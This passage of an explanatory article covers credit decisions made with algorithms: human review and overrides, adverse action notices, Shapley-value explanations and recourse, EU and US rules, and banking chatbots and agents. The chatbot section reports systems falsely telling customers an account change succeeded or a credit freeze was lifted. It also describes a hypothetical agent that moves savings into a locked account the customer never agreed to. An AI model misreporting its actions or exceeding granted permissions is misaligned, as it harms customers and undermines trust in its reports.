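If a review costs $60, a lender that considers only its own profit will refer the first two applicants to a person. If it also counts the applicant's loss, it will refer the third as well. Lenders have little reason to count that loss unless a regulator or their own policy requires it, so without such a requirement they will probably refer too few people.

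Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer correctly identifies the thin-file applicant's risk with probability a, the review is worth $480a − $300 to the lender. At 75% accuracy that comes to $60, which barely covers the cost of the review. Below 62.5%, the lender would do better to ignore the reviewer and refuse all such applicants.

Reviewers have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that refer cases to human experts, adds a penalty for each case that waits in the queue. A car buyer may lose the car while her application waits, so a busy lender should start with the cases where a review would help most.

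### Whether the reviewer knows more than the model

The best-known experiment in favour of human discretion involved trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that gives suppliers a machine-generated credit score and recommended credit limit for each customer. They gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit, and told them to use it to reflect private information. The data covered nearly 500,000 customers.

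Suppliers with the slider departed from the recommendations 18% more than the others, but didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, their defaults, defined as late payments, fell by 13% more. The gain came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For other customers, the model did just as well without human adjustments. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales.

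The results cover only two months, and the researchers did not register their subgroups in advance. Costello also served on the scoring company's advisory board. More importantly for consumer credit, a loan officer reviewing a stranger's application lacks what a supplier hears from dealing with the same customer month after month, which includes things that never reach a credit file.

An experiment with US car loans had the opposite result. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to software. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse than the software on risky and complex ones. This weakens the usual case for referral, since lenders would normally pass these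 harder loans to a person.

The trial covered about 2 million applications and 140,000 resulting loans. Some of the software's extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. Some of the human underwriters' poor performance probably came from their incentives, which a lender could fix. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, and Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters approved many risky loans just below that threshold, apparently to win business. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The trial compared human underwriters to full automation, so it does not show how well people do when they review a case with the model's estimate.

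*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loans with the help of a model. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the model was already very accurate and that people improved on it in a small number of cases. They did best when they overrode it because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, and frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the model's main reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but it made their overrides more accurate. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

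Two other studies suggest that reviewers need both good information and a reason to use it well. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators improved significantly when they had both plenty of information about the applicant and an explanation from the model. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that small-business loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, which does not fit neatly into a data field, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

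### Automation bias and selective override

A reviewer can show both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it too readily.

In 2023 the European Commission's research centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The loan applicants were people who had earlier decided how much of a small sum to pay back, so participants' earnings depended on whom they chose.

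Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap between the grades was wide, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers interpreted this as algorithm aversion. But the recommendations still influenced participants, who slightly favoured women without AI, showed no preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the discrimination, even though participants often ignored the AI and knew that it took gender into account.

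Larger studies of real decisions come from American courts, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide on bail. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive one. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges information and also changes how much blame they risk for a bad decision. A bank employee who approves a loan against the model's advice may likewise expect more blame if it goes bad. Judges also followed the recommendations unevenly, and recommending leniency widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores.

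*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines whether judges improved decisions by overriding an algorithm. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

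The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but in a survey they put more weight on facts the algorithm lacked, such as drug use and ability to pay bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and became stricter after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had committed a serious crime. Sargeant and colleagues cite these results as evidence about lenders' overrides, but the figures may not apply to lending because judges and loan officers face different pressures.

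### Who bears the burden of referral

A lender that refers uncertain cases to a person will refer some groups more than others. Suppose it refers 30% of applicants with thin files and 5% of the rest. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B have thin files, it refers 10% of group A and 15% of group B.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that when lenders send uncertain cases to a loan officer, some people get a fast, consistent decision while others wait longer and depend on the judgement of whichever officer they get. In the version they analyse, the officer does not see the model's prediction for these cases, which loses useful information. They think this process could amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which resembles disparate impact in US law. A firm can defend a rule with this effect by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender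 could argue that reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but it would need evidence that human review reduces them and that a milder measure would not be enough.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction", in which the officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. This avoids a separate track for uncertain cases, but if the model predicts that a woman with a thin file will repay, the flag may prompt a nervous or prejudiced officer to refuse her. They accept that nobody yet knows whether flags improve decisions in practice.

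One reply to their argument is that the burden depends on what would have happened without the referral. The thin-file applicant at 0.12 would have been refused, so a review delays her by a few days but gives her an even chance of a loan. Someone the model would have approved faces a delay and a new risk of refusal if referred. A lender could therefore automatically approve anyone whose estimate is below the cut-off and refer only those it would otherwise refuse. It would then approve some bad risks, such as the applicant at 0.08 whose true figure is 0.14, and some of those borrowers would end up with debts they could not repay. Groups with more thin files would still face the delay, but most of the people waiting would have something to gain.

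### What makes a review real

A lender can name a person as the decision-maker without giving them a real chance to change the decision. Sargeant and colleagues warn that UK law may encourage this, because some safeguards apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement.

A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it will rarely have grounds to disagree. She needs to be able to ask for a payslip, call the applicant or hear why a payment was late, all of which takes time. If her time costs the lender $40 an hour, $60 pays for a 90-minute review. She would have only eight minutes per case if she had to clear 60 in an eight-hour day.

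The reviewer also needs the authority to overturn the result. Lu told ASU News that banks should define who makes the decision and when staff may override the model, and should regularly check how overrides affect both kinds of mistake. Most reviewers will learn to agree with the model if overriding it requires a manager's signature and agreeing takes one click. The slider in the trade-credit experiment made overriding easier by letting suppliers change the recommended limit in the scoring company's report itself, which many of them needed to get a loan approved internally. The professionals in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

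*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents, treats human review as part of the system to be tested, and lenders could do the same. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording how uncertain the model was, whether this triggered a flag or referral, and whether and why the reviewer agreed. An override rate is useful but hard to interpret on its own. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers are accepting the model's decisions without checking them, or that the model is right. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers have good judgement, as the bail judges showed.

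The lender therefore has to check whether applicants repaid after reviewers overrode the model. Suppose reviewers approve 500 applicants to whom the model gave a 12% chance of default. If about 20 of them default, the reviewers found good risks that the model missed. If about 60 default, the reviewers did no better than picking at random from applicants with that score. When reviewers refuse applicants the model would have approved, the lender can't see whether they would have repaid (the selective labels problem), so checking those overrides would again require approving some of these applicants at random.

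It can take a year or more to learn how a loan turns out. A lender can test its reviewers sooner by adding cases with a deliberate error to their queue, such as a recommendation to refuse someone because of another person's missed payments, and counting how many they catch.

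## Explaining a refusal and letting the applicant contest it

A refused applicant can catch some mistakes that a lender's staff would miss, because she knows her income and debts better than they do. But she can catch them only if she knows what the decision relied on.

### What an American lender must disclose

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for the regulator's examiners, the lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to do so. The notice must be in writing, name the lender, describe the action and identify the federal agency that enforces the law. The lender must also either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If it chooses the second option, it does not have to explain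 its decision unless she asks.

The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the model scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, though the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a factor even if its link to repayment is unclear. One Mexican card company counts how often applicants press backspace, and a US lender that refused someone largely for pressing it too often would have to tell her so. If the software refers a borderline case to a person who then refuses it, the reasons must cover both the score and the person's review.

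The notice can still be very brief. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short, but it may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements related to adverse action notifications* (2025) also rejects "income insufficient" for the lender's internal standards, because the regulation doesn't allow reasons that merely refer to such standards.

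The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender relies on outside information such as a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score but do not replace the lender's own reasons for refusing. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that someone refused after a review of her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

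The CFPB explained how these rules apply to algorithms in two circulars, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In Circular 2022-03, the bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms, as Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) reports. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms, whose standard checklists may not include the reason an algorithm refused someone.

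The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the refusal, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. Neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The bureau's 2026 changes to the regulation dealt with discrimination and did not change the notice rules. Lenders no longer have a clear warning from their regulator, and a court may now have to decide whether a reason such as "spending habits" is specific enough.

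### How lenders work out the reasons

Suppose a score starts at 100, adds 4 points for each year of credit history and subtracts 1 point for each percentage point of the card limit in use. The pass mark is 90. An applicant with 4 years of history and 50% of her limit in use scores 66, so the lender refuses her. To find the main reason, the lender compares each of her inputs with somebody else's.

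| Compared with | Points lost on history | Points lost on card use |
|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (8 years, 45%) | 16 | 5 |
| The average approved applicant (9 years, 20%) | 20 | 30 |

The main reason for her refusal is her short credit history when the lender compares her with the average applicant, but her high card use when it compares her with the average approved applicant. Both explanations are correct, and both use the same application and scoring formula.

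The commentary lets lenders compare a refused applicant either with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. The choice of group can change how the reasons for refusal rank. A lender using two inputs would probably list both, but if it uses 50 and has room for four reasons, that choice can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

A machine-learning model has no fixed number of points per input, so the lender needs a more general method. A common one uses Shapley values, which come from a theory of how to divide a team's winnings among its members. The lender starts with the average applicant, switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. Since the changes can depend on the order, the lender averages each input's change over every possible order.

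Suppose the model also subtracts 12 points from anyone who has less than five years of history and uses at least half her limit. The applicant is now 33 points below the average applicant. If the lender switches history first, history lowers her score by 16 points and card use by 17. If it switches card use first, card use lowers her score by 5 points and history by 28. The Shapley values are the averages, −22 for history and −11 for card use, which split the extra penalty equally between the two inputs.

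The general formula, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out in a survey of the field, is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ].

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of input j, n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. Twenty inputs have over a million combinations, so software such as SHAP, the best-known tool, uses shortcuts.

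Shapley values have four attractive properties. They add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the baseline. Two inputs that always have the same effect get the same value, and an input that never has any effect gets zero. If a lender adds two models together, each input's value in the combined model is the sum of its values in the two models. Once the lender has defined v, no other method has all four properties. But the properties don't determine which baseline the lender should use. In the simple score, −16 and −5 are the Shapley values for one baseline, and −20 and −30 are the Shapley values for another.

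Shapley values also do not show whether a refusal was right, because the formula does not take into account whether anyone repaid. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany reached the same conclusion about the most popular explanation methods. Explanations can hide discrimination too. Popoola and Sheppard cite experiments in which researchers manipulated SHAP to produce innocent-looking reasons for a discriminatory model, and a study that found poorer explanations for minority groups.

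### What the applicant could change

A reason such as "length of credit history" gives the applicant little idea of what to do next. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval, and recourse is her ability to make such a change. Under the simple score, she needs 24 more points. She could wait six years, or pay off $480 to cut her card use from 50% to 26% of a $2,000 limit. Paying down the card is quicker, even if the notice lists short history as the main reason for refusal.

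Some counterfactuals are useless because they call for changes an applicant cannot make, such as becoming older or undoing a default. A program searching for the smallest change will suggest these changes unless someone specifies which inputs can move and in which direction. The program also needs a way to compare different kinds of change, such as a year's wait and $480.

Advice that looks feasible can fail when changing one input also changes another. Suppose the lender measures history as the average age of the applicant's accounts. She could open a second card with a $2,000 limit, which would halve her card use to 25% and, if nothing else changed, raise her score to 91. But the new account would also halve the average age of her accounts to two years, so her score would be 83 and the lender would refuse her again. She would then have another card to manage and another application on her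 file.

The lender may also change the rules while she is saving. If it raises the pass mark from 90 to 95, her $480 no longer gets her the loan. A fair lender would either honour its advice for a few months or warn her that the advice might expire.

Finally, she can follow the advice without becoming a safer borrower. If she borrows from her sister to pay down the card, her score rises but she owes as much as before. If she uses her emergency savings, she may be more likely to miss a payment the next time her hours fall. A lender should recommend only changes that would make borrowers more likely to repay.

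### The European court's ruling

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her uncreditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what it had told the operator.

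A Viennese court asked the EU court what the company had to tell CK under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Viennese court's appointed expert wanted the company to disclose a lot, including the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result.

The EU court held that someone subject to an automated decision, as the GDPR defines it, has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". That person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how it led to the result. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The company must explain the decision even if its model is complex. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell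 CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They also required the company to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had sent her.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling also meant that Austria could not keep a rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of the applicant's right of access.

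The explanation is meant to help people use their other GDPR rights, such as asking for a person to intervene and contesting the decision. The American notice rules give applicants reasons but no comparable right to make the lender reconsider.

A counterfactual alone could leave a serious error undiscovered. If a credit bureau has put a stranger's unpaid debt on CK's file, "reduce your card use to 26%" may be true, but the real remedy is to remove the debt. The court noted that she has a separate right to see and check her personal data. Colorado will give bank customers a similar right from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes.

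### Whether people can spot the errors

The European court assumed that people who understand a decision are better able to challenge it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's FCA and the University of Warwick, tested a version of this assumption in an online experiment with 8,860 UK adults. Each person judged five fictional credit decisions, of which two were right and three were wrongful refusals, and earned money for correct answers.

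In one wrongful refusal, the lender's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm relied only on past debt collections, although the applicant earned £180,000 and used just 11% of his available credit. In the third, the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm had considered and described how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly.

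| Decision | All the data | Inputs that mattered | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Relied on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored relevant information | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

(Rounding may shift some figures by a point.)

Nearly everyone noticed wrong data, whichever explanation they saw. Faults in the algorithm's reasoning were harder to spot, and more detail about that reasoning made people worse at spotting them. The group that saw all the data accepted the correct refusal about as often as the others, so its members were not simply objecting to everything. Yet they were the least confident, with 72% feeling able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76–78% in the other groups.

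Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. That seems plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it. Every group also received an explanation, so the results don't show how much any of the four explanations helped. The researchers used one example of each error and a much simpler algorithm than most lenders would use. Participants also knew that the algorithm might be wrong and had no loan at stake. An applicant who has just been refused may study the letter more carefully, or may be too discouraged to read it.

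The messages in the study's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) described a tool that flagged risky applications for staff and did not make decisions alone, but fewer than half of the participants correctly identified the algorithm's role. The lesson for UK lenders is to test their letters by counting how many errors readers catch, because readers' confidence was a poor guide.

### Who gets the decisions that are harder to explain

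Explanations may also be poorer for some groups than for others. In August 2026, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, examined a model with two parts. The first is a logistic regression with readable weights. The second uses decision trees to correct the first part's errors, and is much harder to explain. For each person, the researchers calculated how much of the prediction came from the readable part:

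readable share = first part's probability / (first part's probability + size of the correction).

They called a prediction opaque if this share was below 70%. Their data came from surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. In the test data, 66% of rural people got an opaque prediction, compared with 48% of urban people. The figures were 68% for people with no more than primary education and 36% for those with more schooling. They were 70% for Ugandans and 48% for Kenyans. Men and women got opaque predictions at almost the same rate.

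However, the model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, and this affects the readable share. The same correction lowers the share more when the first part's probability is low. A correction of 0.04 leaves a readable share of 94% if that probability is 0.60, but only 60% if it is 0.06. Rural and less educated people were less likely to have an account, so some of the gap may come from the formula itself.

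In a model of default, a low probability means a safe borrower, so the pattern could reverse. The researchers also used Taiwanese credit card data, in which 12.5% of people with opaque predictions defaulted, compared with 69.5% of those with the most readable ones. A lender using that model could therefore explain most of its refusals. The East African results give lenders good reason to check who gets weaker explanations, but they do not show that rural borrowers get them in practice.

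Kanziga and colleagues had no credit files, so they classed people as thin-file based on education, phone access and formal work. The readable share averaged 0.72 for this group and 0.70 for everyone, so the study does not show that people with thin files get more opaque predictions. The group also gained the most from the opaque part, which raised its AUC from 0.782 to 0.840, compared with 0.854 to 0.869 overall. The thin-file estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that making a model easier to explain could make it less accurate for the people credit scores already serve badly.

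### Explanations or tested accuracy

Some people conclude from results like these that regulators should worry less about explaining every refusal and more about testing models. A tester with 10,000 decisions can find a faulty rule that no applicant could detect from one letter. In the FCA experiment, about half of the people given the most effective explanation still didn't notice that income had been ignored. If lenders could meet the demand for explanations only by using a simpler, less accurate model, some applicants would get clearer letters but be refused loans they should have received.

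This argument is strong for faults in a model's logic but weak for wrong data. Suppose a bureau's error puts strangers' unpaid debts on the files of 50 out of 10,000 applicants, and the lender refuses all 50. Even if all of them would have repaid, the wrong refusals make up only 0.5% of the lender's decisions. Its accuracy tests may miss even those, because it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. Most of the 50 would recognise the mistake immediately if the lender showed them the debt.

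Other defenders of explanations think a lender owes its reasons to anyone it turns away, even if explanations never correct an error. Accuracy tests cannot refute that view, but a lender that gave misleading reasons would not meet the obligation.

A lender can often use its most accurate model and still let applicants correct their records, because it can list an applicant's data and where it came from however complex the model is. It would then need to run the application again with the corrected data. This works for a credit file or a few months of bank transactions, but not for a phone-based model with 5,500 inputs, because no applicant could check a list that long.

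## Chatbots and agents that handle customers' accounts

A customer who has a problem after a loan is approved often reaches a chatbot first. Customer support was the leading customer-facing use of AI, at 74%, in a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in Mills's review for the FCA. Chatbots began by answering questions, and some can now change accounts and move money.

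### From message to handover

When Denise misses an instalment and writes "they cut my hours, can't pay till the 28th", the chatbot has to recognise what she wants, look up her account and the lender's policy, write an answer, make any changes needed, and hand her to staff if it cannot help. If each of these five steps works 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five work about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), so about one customer in ten would run into a failure.

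Older chatbots recognise requests by matching keywords or offering a menu. Newer ones estimate how likely each kind of request is, perhaps 80% for a change of payment date, 15% for hardship and 5% for a question about fees. A chatbot that acts only on the most likely request will move Denise's payment date and miss the hardship. The lender can avoid this by setting a low cut-off for serious requests, such as passing on any message with at least a 5% chance of hardship. CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a study of the US market and customers' complaints, warns that some systems recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. Someone who writes "there's $60 gone and it wasn't me" may never get an investigation.

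The software then searches the lender's documents for passages that resemble the question, and gives them to the LLM along with the account record. If the search returns last year's hardship policy, or the one for credit cards, even a faithful summary will be wrong. Disputes are harder still because the record itself may be wrong. The CFPB describes chatbots that repeat the information a customer is disputing. In one complaint, an automated system kept confirming that a customer's credit report was unfrozen while a mortgage company could not open it. The customer and the mortgage company spent two weeks trying to reach a person.

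An LLM can also misread the right policy, so it is safer to have ordinary software calculate the amounts and dates and let the LLM write only the sentences around them. The CFPB based its warnings about invented answers on tests of early versions of ChatGPT and its rivals, which were much weaker than current models.

A chatbot changes an account by sending a command to the account system. The command can fail even though the chatbot tells the customer it succeeded, or it can make only some of the changes needed. If the lender's system moves Denise's due date but not her direct debit, the lender will still try to collect on the old date and she may pay an overdraft fee. One customer told the CFPB that a chat service had twice promised to open a dispute and give a temporary refund within 48 hours, but no dispute ever appeared. The complaint doesn't make clear whether software or staff wrote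 the replies. A chatbot should check the account record before confirming a change, and give the customer a reference number.

The last step is the handover to a person, which typically fails because the customer is caught in what the CFPB calls a "doom loop". One person received a letter about a debt they did not owe, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in, though they had no account. Another got stuck in a loop while trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit file. Most loops would end if the chatbot transferred the customer to a person, along with the conversation so far, after two failed attempts or whenever the customer asked. Staff would also have to be available at weekends, since a customer who reports fraud on Saturday gets little help from a queue that opens on Monday.

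Complaints like these show how chatbots fail, but not how often, because the people who complain are not a random sample of the roughly 98 million Americans who used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry still relied on simple scripts that year. The CFPB now marks its press release about the study as archived.

### Rare requests and the wrong measure of success

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 100,000 contacts a month. Most are about balances or lost passwords, but 2,000 are from people dealing with fraud, a disputed payment or hardship. The chatbot recognises 90% of these serious cases and passes them to specialists, but misses the other 200. Those misses are only 0.2% of all contacts, so a manager who looks at the overall error rate will see little wrong.

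The bank can catch more of the serious cases if it accepts more false alarms. Say the chatbot currently passes on 3% of the ordinary contacts by mistake, or 2,940 people. With a lower cut-off, it might catch 98% of the serious cases and pass on 8% of the ordinary ones, or 7,840 people. The bank would then reach another 160 people in trouble each month, and staff would deal with 4,900 more false alarms. At four minutes each, those would take about 327 hours, or roughly two hours for each extra person reached, which is worthwhile if it stops somebody losing $2,000 to a fraudster.

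A bank has little reason to make that change if it judges its chatbot by the share of contacts that don't reach staff, often called the containment rate. This measure counts people who gave up as successes, along with the 200 whom the chatbot failed to recognise. The table compares two fictional chatbots.

| Of 100,000 contacts | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from staff | 70,000 | 80,000 |
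| Solved by the chatbot | 66,000 | 62,000 |
| Kept from staff but not solved | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Serious cases missed, out of 2,000 | 40 | 200 |

Chatbot B has the higher containment rate, although it solves fewer problems and misses five times as many serious cases. A customer who tries three times before giving up can count as three successes.

Containment is appealing because it tracks the bank's savings. The CFPB cites a 2017 industry forecast that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction, which would come to $70,000 a month for 100,000 contacts. If the 200 people whom the chatbot misses lose an average of $350 each, their total losses equal the bank's savings, and they may have to bear those losses themselves.

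A better measure is whether the problem is still solved a week later, counting any repeat contact by chat, phone or branch. Missed serious cases are harder to count because they are rare. If staff read 1,000 random conversations from the 80,000 that chatbot B kept, they would expect to find two or three. The bank would learn more by writing 500 test messages in the words of customers in trouble. If the chatbot catches 450 of them, its true rate for messages of that kind is probably between 87% and 93%. The bank can also check whether customers who claimed fraud or defaulted had tried the chatbot first.

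### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has published some of the most favourable figures on chatbot service. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that the time to resolve a request had dropped from 11 minutes to under two.

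These are a company's own before-and-after figures, and the fall in time may partly reflect which requests the assistant took. If the easier two thirds of requests used to take five minutes and the rest took 23, the old average would be 11 minutes. An assistant that handles the easier requests in two minutes should then be compared with the earlier five minutes, which is still an improvement that benefits customers. The drop in repeat inquiries is harder to interpret, because people also stop asking when they give up or switch to the phone.

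In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) carries the interview and reports that the company had stopped hiring for over a year while it built up its AI. His comments don't necessarily contradict the earlier figures, because an assistant can match staff on average satisfaction and still serve customers with difficult problems badly.

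The change of course was also smaller than it sounded. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna would still not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. According to March's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025), Siemiatkowski then clarified that the company was not abandoning AI in customer service. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

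Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a different mistake in July 2025, when it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot, a chatbot that answers phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But the Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

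The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If weekly calls would have risen from 50,000 to 56,000 without the bot, and the bot removed 2,000, staff would still have had 54,000 to answer, more than before. The case is good evidence that a bank can misjudge how many staff it needs, but it doesn't show much about whether the bot gave callers good answers. To find that out, a bank would have to randomly assign similar calls to the bot or to staff and check what had happened to each customer a month later.

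### Customers who most need a person

Chatbots could help some people whom call centres serve badly. Klarna's assistant works around the clock in more than 35 languages. Without a service like this, a night-shift worker who speaks little English may have to wait in a phone queue during the day, then have a conversation she can't follow.

However, a chatbot that replies in a language may still understand it less well than others. The CFPB found that people with limited English could struggle with older chatbots, which developers had trained on few dialects. An overall catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 serious contacts in the earlier example come from people with limited English. The chatbot could catch 90% of all serious contacts yet miss 37% of the people with limited English who need urgent help, compared with 7% of everyone else who does. The bank would need to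 write its test messages in the languages, spelling and slang that its customers use.

Some customers cannot reach the chatbot. A person whose phone has been stolen cannot open the app to report the theft. People without a smartphone, or with little data left on their plan, depend on phone lines and branches. They will wait longer if the bank cuts staff there because most customers use chat.

These problems are worse when the customer is distressed. The CFPB cites research showing that anxiety changes how people judge risk and make decisions, and a survey in which 78% of chatbot users needed to contact a person afterwards. A customer being coached through a transfer by a fraudster on the phone may tell the chatbot that everything is fine. But speed also matters in a fraud, and a chatbot can freeze a card within seconds. The bank can unfreeze it later if the alarm was false. Sheldon Mills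 expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks from end to end while people handle disputes and suspected fraud. Under that division, the chatbot would freeze the card at once and a person would handle the rest of the case.

Firms do not always reserve their staff for the customers who need them most. Sacra reports that Siemiatkowski planned to use people for "VIP" service while AI answered the easy questions. If firms keep human help for valuable customers, Denise is unlikely to get it in the month her employer cuts her hours. The CFPB says automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive a fee. Consumer Reports warns that systems built for efficiency can leave customers to correct the firm's mistakes.

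### Agents that move money

One argument for letting agents move money is that customers lose out on interest by leaving their savings in low-interest accounts. Sheldon Mills estimates that these accounts hold £300 billion in the UK, so each extra percentage point of interest would earn savers £3 billion a year. Many people never get round to switching, and an agent could do it for them.

Such an agent needs clear consent, which is harder to give than it seems. If Denise tells it to keep her savings in the best account, it may choose the highest rate and lock up her money for a year, which she never agreed to. A well-designed agent would turn her request into specific permissions that state which accounts it may use, how much it may move, whom it may pay and when the permissions end. The supplier's interests matter too. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a waiting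 list, opened in November 2026, for an assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products for the customer, who pays on arrival. Klarna makes money when people shop, so its agent may not give the best advice on whether to buy anything.

Spending limits contain the damage when an agent goes wrong. The most it can lose is

daily limit × days until somebody notices.

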